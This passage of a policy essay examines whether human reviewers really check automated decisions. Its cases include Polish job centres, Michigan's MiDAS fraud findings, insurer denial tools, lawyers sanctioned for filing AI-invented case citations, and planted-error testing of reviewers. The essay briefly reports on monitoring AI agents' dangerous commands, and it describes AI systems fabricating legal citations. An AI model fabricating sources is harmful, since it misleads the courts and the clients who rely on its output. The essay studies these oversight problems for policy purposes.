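Sánchez reports that hundreds of hospitals used an American sepsis-warning system before an independent study found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Unlike an individual doctor, a hospital can negotiate for test results before it buys such a system. *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024) advises hospitals to use their bargaining power to make developers accept more of the liability and carry enough insurance to pay for it. These contracts are rarely public, so it is hard to know how many hospitals succeed.

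Some AI firms accept liability when no doctor checks the result. Digital Diagnostics sells a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the images, and carries malpractice insurance for the system's performance. In the trial that supported its approval, the system detected 87.2 percent of cases and cleared 90.7 percent of people without the disease. Like Waymo, the company cannot blame a human overseer for the system's mistakes, so it has a strong financial reason to reduce them.

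## Benefits, insurance claims and court filings: review at volume

A radiologist usually has minutes to look at a scan, but caseworkers and insurance doctors who sign off on a computer's decisions may have seconds per case and thousands of cases a month. The easiest way to measure their work is the *override rate*, the share of decisions they reverse. This rate is often tiny, but what that means depends on how often the computer is wrong.

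### Polish job centres

In 2014 Poland's job centres began using a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups by their "employment potential". *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes how a counsellor interviewed each person and chose from preset answers, which the program combined with data already on file to produce a score. About a third of people landed in the lowest group, which excluded them from most kinds of help, and they had no right of appeal. The counsellor could change the result, but she had to type a justification, and the screen displayed a warning that the system recorded every change.

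Counsellors changed 0.58 percent of the results. Each was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people, and in December 2014 the average interview took 5.2 minutes. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, most counsellors lacked the time to consider decisions in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. They therefore had the same reason to defer to the system as a doctor whose hospital questions every override but never an approval.

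This looks like rubber-stamping, but the override rate alone can't prove it, because a careful counsellor would also rarely overrule an excellent program. The rate does set an upper limit on the share of errors that counsellors catch. If the program is wrong in 10 percent of cases and counsellors change 0.58 percent of results, they can't have corrected more than 5.8 percent of the errors, even if every change was right.

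| Program's error rate | Highest possible catch rate with 0.58% overrides |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100% |
| 2% | 29% |
| 10% | 6% |
| 30% | 2% |

Nobody seems to have measured the Polish program's error rate, which would be hard because "employment potential" has no agreed correct value. But the program was probably not excellent. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that it used unreliable data, misapplied a psychometric model, and relied on a formula its designers had fitted to their own assumptions. The bottom rows of the table therefore seem more realistic than the top one.

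The official rate also misses some of the counsellors' influence. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, found that staff worked around the program without openly correcting it. For example, the list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so counsellors had to pick something else. Some used their own judgement to make sure that homeless people ended up in the lowest group regardless of the score they would otherwise have received, which did little to protect them from the program.

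When the results were wrong, unemployed people lost access to help and could not appeal. Outside pressure eventually stopped the program. Poland's audit office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory, and in 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have specified what data the program used. The government then decided to scrap it by December 2019.

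### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan has better evidence on errors because the state reviewed its decisions. From October 2013 to August 2015, its unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for fraudulent benefit claims. In 2014 the agency recorded more than 26,000 fraud cases, over five times the yearly average, according to Michigan Public (2015). The penalty could be four times the overpayment. One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, received a bill for $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty.

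MiDAS made many of these findings by itself and referred others to an investigator. The state later reviewed 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed, and the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the results.

| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
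| MiDAS, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

(An often-quoted figure of 93 percent comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported.)

The investigators' findings were reversed less often, but the investigators may have received different cases, so the difference in reversal rates does not measure how many errors they caught. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat, so a reversal does not always mean that the person owed nothing.

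Still, the state reversed nearly half of the findings that had involved an investigator. More careful review might not have prevented many of these errors, because staff had to follow the same rules as the computer. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* describes decision trees that required a finding of fraud whenever someone failed to answer a questionnaire, whether staff or the computer applied them. Another rule spread a person's wages evenly over three months, so someone who had worked for only part of that time could appear to have been working while claiming benefits. Midway through the review of the investigators' cases, this rule accounted for 72 percent of the reversals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*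 (2017).

A consulting firm, CSG, had advised Michigan to let an examiner review the computer's recommendations. It also suggested that examiners should need a manager's approval to disagree with the computer but not to agree with it, which would have given them a reason not to object.

The state stopped automated fraud findings in August 2015, and in January 2017 the governor signed a law that banned them unless a human verified them, Associated Press (2017) reported. Fraud penalties seem to have fallen sharply at first. For two common types of case, the agency opened 4,506 investigations in 2018 and imposed only $36,756 in penalties, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023). These figures cover fewer kinds of case than the 2014 total, and the agency had also stopped averaging wages, so human review can't explain the whole drop.

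By 2023 the number of investigations had climbed back up. In less than a year, the agency opened 30,938 investigations of the same two types and imposed $12.5 million in penalties. It attributes the increase largely to better data matching and more replies from employers. That could be true, but its figures don't include how many of the new findings were wrong, so they can't show whether the human decisions are much better than MiDAS's.

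Taxpayers paid most of the known costs. The state refunded more than $20.8 million and agreed to a further $20 million class settlement, to which a court gave final approval in January 2024, according to the State of Michigan's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The settlement averages roughly $450 per reversed finding. In a separate suit, a federal appeals court ruled for the agency's supervisors because they had not violated clearly established law, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

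In that suit, CSG and the software's developer, FAST, argued that the plaintiffs had no case because staff as well as MiDAS had been involved in deciding their claims. The trial judge disagreed because the staff had applied the same mandatory rules as the software. He looked at what the staff were free to decide, much as the EU court looked at how strongly lenders relied on SCHUFA's scores.

### Health insurers' denials

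In many American states, a doctor must review a claim before an insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. ProPublica obtained internal records showing that Cigna, one of the largest insurers, used a system called PxDx to compare each test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which the company would pay. When they did not match, the claim went to a Cigna doctor, who could reject it in a batch without opening the patient's file.

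Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One doctor denied 121,000, which would take about 40 hours at that speed. The records do not include an override rate, but one is hardly needed, because nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system speeds up payment, and that the reviews do not deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. The matching rule may also be right in most cases, since some tests are unnecessary for some conditions. But a patient with an unusual case needs somebody to read the file. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received a $350 bill for a vitamin D test that Cigna considered unnecessary, although the test had found a deficiency. An outside reviewer ruled in his favor seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

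An insurer can gain from acting on a bad recommendation, unlike the surgeon in the earlier model, who loses money. Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. If it wrongly denies 100 claims of $350 each and all five appeals succeed, it pays back $1,750 of the $35,000 it withheld. Lawsuits may not change this incentive much, because under the federal law that governs most employers' health plans, a patient who wins can generally recover the unpaid benefit but not punitive damages.

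A real review would also have been expensive. Former executives told ProPublica that processing an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, it expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If its doctors had been required to read each file, Cigna would probably have spent less by continuing to pay for the test. A strictly enforced duty to review could therefore help patients even if the doctors never caught an error, because small denials would cost insurers more than they saved. But insurers would also pay for more useless tests, which would raise premiums.

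Cigna's nominal oversight has created some legal risk. In 2025 a federal judge in California let part of a class action go ahead, partly because Cigna's own terms called for a doctor to evaluate medical need, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). The judge dismissed the plaintiffs' direct claims for benefits. Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". By August 2026 the company had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), but the parties were still gathering evidence, and so far the patients have paid for the care they were denied coverage for.

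UnitedHealth faces a similar suit over nH Predict, a tool that forecasts how long an older patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. The company says the tool only guides staff and that doctors make the coverage decisions. But the news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the forecast. If so, the company was judging the people meant to oversee the tool by how closely they followed it. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) reports that the suit has survived a major challenge and forced UnitedHealth to turn over internal information.

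The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate. This widely circulated figure is the share of appealed denials that were later reversed. Across American insurers covered by federal data, patients appealed only about 0.2 percent of the 49 million denials in 2021, Rogin reported for PBS. If 200 people out of 100,000 appeal and 180 win, at least 180 denials were wrong, but the other 99,800 could be nearly all right or nearly all wrong. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so 90 percent is probably too high for denials as a whole. To find the real rate, someone would have to re-examine a random sample of denials.

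### Laws that require a clinician to decide

California responded to such cases with SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025. Under this law, only a doctor or another qualified health professional, not software, may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. An insurer's AI must also take into account the patient's own medical history and circumstances. Regulators can fine insurers that break the rules.

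SB 1120's provision on medical history could matter most, because a system like PxDx, which compares only a diagnosis with a procedure, would struggle to comply. The clinician requirement adds less, because California already required a clinician to make these decisions and Cigna had doctors signing its denials. The law does not set a minimum time per case or a maximum caseload. It also does not apply to the many employer health plans that federal law exempts from state insurance rules.

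No study seems to have tested yet whether SB 1120 has changed denial rates, review times or the share of denials that were wrong. A fall in denials would not show that the law had improved review, since an insurer could deny fewer claims without reading more files. Arizona's law, which took effect only in July 2026, goes a little further by requiring a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent judgement.

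### Lawyers and invented citations

Benefits agencies and insurers rarely bear the full consequences of their bad decisions, but lawyers who file AI-written documents come much closer to doing so. A lawyer who signs a US court filing vouches for its legal arguments and can't excuse herself by blaming the software. If the AI has invented a case, anyone can find out by looking it up, and the opposing lawyer has a strong reason to check. The AI firm generally pays nothing. If liability makes users check AI output, it should do so among these lawyers.

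The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, where a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers said he had not known that ChatGPT could invent cases. Lawyers have had plenty of warning since then, but the number of filings with made-up citations has kept growing.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material. In May 2025, Business Insider found that it held 10 decisions from 2023, 37 from 2024 and 73 from the first five months of 2025. The New York Times put the total at 509 that November, and NPR put it at more than 1,200 in April 2026, about 800 of them from American courts.

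Lawyers were also using AI more. In surveys by Thomson Reuters, the share of legal organisations using generative AI rose from 14 percent in 2024 to 26 percent in 2025. Over the same period, the monthly number of decisions in the database rose nearly fivefold, from about three to about 15. Cases per organisation using AI therefore rose about two and a half times, which shows no sign of deterrence.

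But the comparison is rough. Each organisation may have used AI for many more filings in 2025, and judges and opponents had learned to look for invented cases. Many of the people in the database have no lawyer, so a survey of legal organisations doesn't cover them. People without lawyers accounted for seven of the ten decisions in 2023, though by May 2025 more than half of that month's cases involved legal professionals. Even 800 American cases are few compared with the millions of documents that lawyers file. Perhaps most lawyers who use AI do check its output, partly because of the sanctions. As with the Polish overrides, nobody can tell without knowing how often AI-assisted filings contain errors in the first place.

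Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford examined 114 American cases from the database in 2025 and found that about 90 percent of the lawyers worked alone or in small firms. Such lawyers are common, but they are still overrepresented among those caught, and they are less likely to have a colleague who checks citations.

A colleague's signature on a filing doesn't always mean the colleague has checked it. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), three lawyers signed a filing in Wyoming that cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist. The judge fined the lawyer who had drafted it $3,000 and removed him from the case. The other two, who had signed without checking it, were fined $1,000 each.

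### Penalty times the chance of detection

Suppose a lawyer needs an hour to check the citations in a brief, at a cost of $300. If 5 percent of AI-drafted briefs contain an invented case, and half of those lead to a $5,000 fine, she has a 2.5 percent chance of being fined for a brief she doesn't check. Her expected loss is $125, which is less than the cost of checking. Checking would save her money only if the fine exceeded $12,000.

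That figure depends on what she believes about the AI. The table shows the smallest penalty that would make a self-interested lawyer check.

| Chance that an invented case leads to a sanction | She thinks 5% of briefs contain one | She thinks 0.5% do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $60,000 | $600,000 |
| 50% | $12,000 | $120,000 |
| 100% | $6,000 | $60,000 |

Most of the early fines were too small by this measure, but some later ones were much larger. A court-appointed official in California ordered two law firms to pay $31,100 in 2025, and NPR reported that a federal court in Oregon had ordered a lawyer to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs. A lawyer also risks her reputation, her client and possibly her licence, which should be worth far more than $12,000 to most lawyers. A lawyer who knows the odds therefore has good reason to check. Those who don't check are probably rushed or underestimate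 the error rate. As the right-hand column shows, a lawyer who underestimates it tenfold needs a penalty ten times as large to have the same reason to check.

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama concluded that fines and embarrassment were not stopping lawyers from filing citations invented by AI, because so many such cases had already occurred. She disqualified three lawyers from the case and ordered them to show her decision to their other clients, to opposing lawyers and to the judges in their other cases. These penalties are harsher, but they may do little to deter a lawyer who is sure that the AI doesn't invent citations.

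Courts could instead raise the chance of detection by checking every citation against a legal database when a lawyer files a document. That would catch invented cases before they did any harm, and because detection would be certain, a much smaller penalty would be enough to deter carelessness. The check would be less useful when an AI cites a real case for something the case does not say. Somebody has to read the case to find that error, and it is harder to prove that the lawyer didn't read it.

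## What makes a mandate produce real checking

A court can look up a citation, but no database shows whether a loan refusal or a fraud finding was right. A tester can measure how well reviewers check such decisions by slipping in cases with known errors and counting how many the reviewers stop.

### Planted errors at airports

For years, airport X-ray machines have sometimes added a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real passenger's bag and given screeners feedback. This method is called threat image projection. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who miss too many of these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

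The planted images also make threats less rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which people found a smaller share of targets when 2 percent of images contained one than when 50 percent did. When targets were rare, people looked at fewer objects and decided sooner that nothing was there. An overseer whose AI makes one mistake in 1,000 cases has the same problem. Planting 20 errors per 1,000 cases would give her 21 to find instead of one and add about 2 percent to her work.

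But people also raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare, so planting errors will probably increase wrongful overrides too. A test that counted only catches would make this worse, because a reviewer could pass by rejecting everything. So the test should also include correct outputs and limit how many of them she can reverse and still pass.

Riz à Porta and colleagues found that screeners at one European airport caught 88 percent of planted images, and earlier studies reported rates of 80 to 90 percent. These results show that regular testing is practical in a busy workplace, but we can't tell whether it made the screeners better because nobody compared them with similar screeners who had no planted images.

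The score also depends on how realistic the images are. When 51 screeners rated 600 of them, they judged 34 percent to contain a visible flaw or an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to recognise fake images could score well and still miss real weapons.

American airports also had trouble with test results. In *Aviation Security*, Grover (2016) testified for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, that some airports had failed to report their screeners' results between 2009 and 2014. GAO blamed software that was incompatible or could not upload the results automatically. The screening agency also tested its checkpoints by sending people through with hidden weapons, but an outside contractor's tests suggested that the agency's results overstated how well screeners performed.

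An employer should therefore not be the only one testing its reviewers. The AI firm is not neutral either if it escapes liability when the reviewers fail. An independent tester would be better, using planted cases based on mistakes the AI has made.

The tester also needs enough cases. Suppose the pass mark is a catch rate of 70 percent.

| Planted errors per reviewer | Chance that a reviewer who catches 80% fails | Chance that a reviewer who catches 60% passes |
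|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9% | 25% |
| 50 | 3% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 2% |

A large insurer could easily plant 100 errors per reviewer each year, but a company that hires ten people a year makes too few decisions to do that. Small users would need to send their reviewers to a shared test.

### Checklists or tests

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares this kind of testing with checklists. A checklist for Article 14 of the AI Act might cover whether the overseer has had training, whether she knows about automation bias, and whether the system has a stop button. An auditor could complete it quickly, but a system could pass even if its overseer never catches an error.

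The alternative is to watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect errors and correct them properly. This requires specialists, and the results from one workplace may not apply to another. A company might also have to repeat the test whenever it changed its software or staff.

Langer and colleagues suggest testing when a checklist does not give a clear enough result. This would save money, but it would miss companies with perfect paperwork and inattentive reviewers. Regulators could also test some companies at random, along with those whose reviewers almost never override the AI. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could always justify its choice afterwards.

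Planted errors are better suited to factual mistakes than to questions of fairness, which may have no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose maker promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80 percent of the highest group's. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75 percent, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 100 percent. The overseer has to judge whether the result is unfair, and a planted case cannot settle whether she judged correctly. The employer can instead look for discrimination across many decisions.

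### Time, caseloads and authority

A reviewer who fails the test may have too many cases. American law has limited the caseload of laboratory staff who read cervical smear tests since the early 1990s, after press reports that laboratories were rushing the tests and missing cancers. Staff may examine at most 100 slides a day, and employers must not treat this maximum as a target. Staff also take a yearly test on slides with known diagnoses, and the laboratory must re-examine at least 10 percent of the cases they consider normal.

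Regulators loosened the limit when machines began to select the parts of each slide for a person to examine. They counted each such slide as half, which raised the maximum to 200 a day. In 2013 a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology recommended that laboratories average no more than 70 a day. A fixed limit for people who review AI output could become outdated in the same way, so regulators might do better to set the share of errors that reviewers must catch and let employers find the caseload at which their staff can meet it.

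The evidence for limiting the length of shifts is mixed. Testers of Claude Code stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. EU rules normally require airport screeners to take a break from X-ray images after 20 minutes, but Buser and colleagues (2020) found that screeners' detection did not decline over an hour, with or without scheduled breaks.

Logs of review times and reversals are easy to keep and can reveal obvious neglect, such as Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that expert witnesses could use them to look for lapses of attention. But a long review time is weak evidence of careful checking, because a reviewer can leave a file open while she does something else. For the same reason, a minimum review time would mostly make reviewers wait longer without checking more carefully.

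The reviewer also needs to be able to overrule the AI without getting into trouble. Employers should require the same explanation for approvals as for overrides, or none for either, which the Polish job centres did not do. Employers should also never judge reviewers by how often they agree with the AI.

An organisation can make time for longer reviews by doing fewer of them. The Swedish breast-screening trial reduced the number of reviews by having only one radiologist read the lower-risk scans. An organisation could go further and send people only the cases where the AI's confidence is low. This works only if the AI's confidence is usually low when it is wrong, so reviewers should also receive a random sample of the high-confidence cases.

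### Making liability depend on the test

Planted errors could also fix a weakness in the liability rules. Making the AI firm pay unless the user was careless works only if courts can judge how careful the user was, and the share of planted errors the user caught is much better evidence of that than a signature.

The test could also change the behaviour of the surgeon who checks the AI only to protect herself and then operates regardless of what she finds. If she cannot tell planted errors from real ones, she has to act on every error she finds, or she will fail the test and lose her protection.

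A law could make the AI firm pay for missed errors when the user's reviewers have met the tested standard. If they have not, the user would pay first and the firm would cover whatever the user could not. Assigning a reviewer would not by itself protect either of them from liability. The law could also require the firm to publish accuracy figures, which should come from cases the firm has not seen so that it cannot choose easy ones.

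Test scores would also help insurers set premiums. Once the AI firm in the worked example has tested its system, the user's checking cuts expected harm from €4 to €2 per use. If the user is liable, an insurer that could see the scores could charge €2 less per use when reviewers pass, which would give the user good reason to spend €1 on checking. Without such information, insurers may refuse to cover the risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI losses from business policies.

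### American proposals for developer liability

The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hashim, Irwin and Ford consider it the strongest of three bills before Congress (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The sponsors say states could adopt stronger protections (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

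The important question for human oversight is who is liable when a person has approved a harmful action. Suppose an AI agent proposes to delete a supplier's records and an employee clicks "approve" without reading. If the law treats the deletion as the employer's decision, developers will have a reason to make their agents ask for approval as often as possible.

*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan has drafted a separate bill, the CLAIM Act, to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Senate negotiators have discussed a duty of care for AI firms. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that this duty would come with a ban on state AI laws. If the duty works like ordinary negligence, it will have little effect on care that courts cannot see.

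The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, has written a model state law that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes and void contracts that force others to cover a developer's losses. Banning such contracts makes sense for catastrophes, since few customers could pay for one. For ordinary errors, a ban could prevent a useful arrangement in which the AI firm compensates the victim and then recovers the money from a user who did not check. The institute's second model law would allow joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the full amount from any responsible company. Under that rule, Tesla would have owed all of the compensation in the Florida case instead of a third.

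Senator Cynthia Lummis's 2025 RISE Act takes the opposite approach. According to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025), it would protect developers from lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, provided the developers disclose how the AI was trained and specified. This could do more than give developers legal cover, because making users liable and the system's accuracy public gave the best result in the surgeon example. But a surgeon could not learn from a description of the training data how often the system is wrong. The trade would be more defensible if developers had to publish independently measured error rates.

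### Objections

Critics expect developer liability to slow useful AI. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that two bills, including one that would treat AI systems as products, would set back American AI and the economy. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI replies that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause.

Strict liability can drive useful AI systems off the market, because developers do not receive all the benefits of their systems. Suppose each use of an AI tool creates €10 of value and causes €5 of harm, but the developer can charge only €3. A strictly liable developer would lose €2 per use and withdraw the tool, although society gains €5 each time someone uses it. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence partly for this reason. He would also let a victim reach a jury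 without further proof of carelessness when an AI does something that would be a crime or serious wrong if a person did it.

Ramakrishnan also worries that, under liability rules, a developer that investigates its system's dangers may create evidence against itself. A hospital that tests its reviewers runs the same risk. A law that relied on voluntary testing would punish the most conscientious companies, so the tests should be compulsory, with a standard penalty for refusing.

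Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. Studdert and colleagues (2006) reviewed 1,452 American malpractice claims and found that for every dollar of compensation, 54 cents went to lawyers, experts and other administration. Under the AI LEAD Act text on Congress.wiki, anyone claiming that an AI's design was defective would usually have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed. This would require expert witnesses, and someone wrongly denied a $350 medical test could not afford them. Small claims need a cheap complaints procedure or a regulator that can order refunds.

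Small companies may struggle with the tests and the liability. Langer and colleagues expect unclear oversight rules to be hardest on businesses without compliance departments, some of which may give up on AI. Shared tests and compulsory insurance would help. But a firm that still cannot afford to pay for the harm its product causes probably should not sell it for high-risk uses.

### Dropping individual review

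If human review is expensive and reviewers catch few problems, a legislature could stop requiring it for every case. Instead, an automated check could screen each output, auditors could re-examine a random sample, and a public body could approve the system before anyone used it. Green favours this kind of prior approval. Anthropic's automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than its human testers did.

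Audits also work well for measuring how often a system is wrong. If auditors re-examine 400 random decisions and find that 10 percent are wrong, the true rate is probably between 7 and 13 percent. Michigan learned how bad its fraud findings were only by reviewing them, and by then people had already paid the penalties. An audit of 400 cases also corrects only the errors in those cases. An automated check can miss the same errors the AI misses, especially if the same company trained both.

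The biggest loss would be people's chance to explain themselves to another person before being harmed. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before cutting off their benefits, and that a written statement is not enough. EU data protection law gives people subject to some fully automated decisions the right to obtain human intervention, express their views and contest the result.

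Unlike routine review, a hearing lets the affected person supply facts missing from the file. Angela Lipps had bank records, while a second detective looking at the same photographs might have made the same mistake. A legislature could therefore drop routine approval in some fields and keep the right to a hearing. But hearings could not replace audits, because so few people appeal.

### An example: a lender

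Suppose a lender receives 20,000 loan applications a year. Its AI makes the wrong recommendation on 600 of them because it misreads the file, for example by counting someone else's debt as the applicant's. Each uncorrected error costs €2,000 and each wrongful override costs €500. The lender can afford 1,000 hours of review at €40 an hour.

It could spend three minutes on every application. If reviewers caught 20 percent of the errors and reversed 0.5 percent of the correct recommendations, they would stop 120 errors and make 97 wrongful overrides. The remaining harm would be about €1.01 million.

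Alternatively, it could spend 24 minutes on each of 2,500 applications, taking the 2,000 for which the AI's confidence is lowest and 500 chosen at random from the rest. Suppose the 2,000 contain 360 of the errors and the random sample contains about seven more. If reviewers caught 70 percent of these errors and reversed 2 percent of the correct recommendations, they would stop 257 errors and make 43 wrongful overrides. The review would cost the same, and the remaining harm would be about €710,000.

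The catch rates are guesses, but the slower review would still stop slightly more errors than the quick one if reviewers caught only 30 percent of the errors they saw. Its advantage depends much more on how well the AI's confidence score predicts errors. If the score were useless, the 2,500 applications would contain only about 75 errors, and reviewers would stop 53 of them, fewer than with the quick review. The lender can use the random sample to detect this problem.

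| | AI firm | Lender | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Publishes independently measured error rates | Compares them with its own results, and compares approval rates between groups | Reports defects |
| Choice of cases | Supplies a reliable confidence score | Sends doubtful cases and a random sample to reviewers | Examines the whole file |
| Planted errors | Lets testers insert files | Pays an outside tester and retrains reviewers who fail | Must catch errors without rejecting too many correct results |
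| Time and authority | Logs review times and reversals | Sets the caseload and protects honest overrides | Explains approvals and overrides alike |
| Liability | Pays for missed errors if reviewers pass the test | Pays first if they fail | Owes applicants nothing |

The tester could give two part-time reviewers 50 faulty files and 50 correct ones each per year. This would take 80 hours and cost €3,200, plus the tester's fee. Making the AI firm bear its share of liability would require a contract or a new law, because the EU's Product Liability Directive does not cover purely financial losses.

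Refused applicants could ask a different employee for a hearing and bring new evidence. If 3 percent of 8,000 refused applicants asked, the 240 one-hour hearings would cost €9,600. The tester could then use the mistakes found in these hearings, with names and other details changed, as the next year's planted errors.
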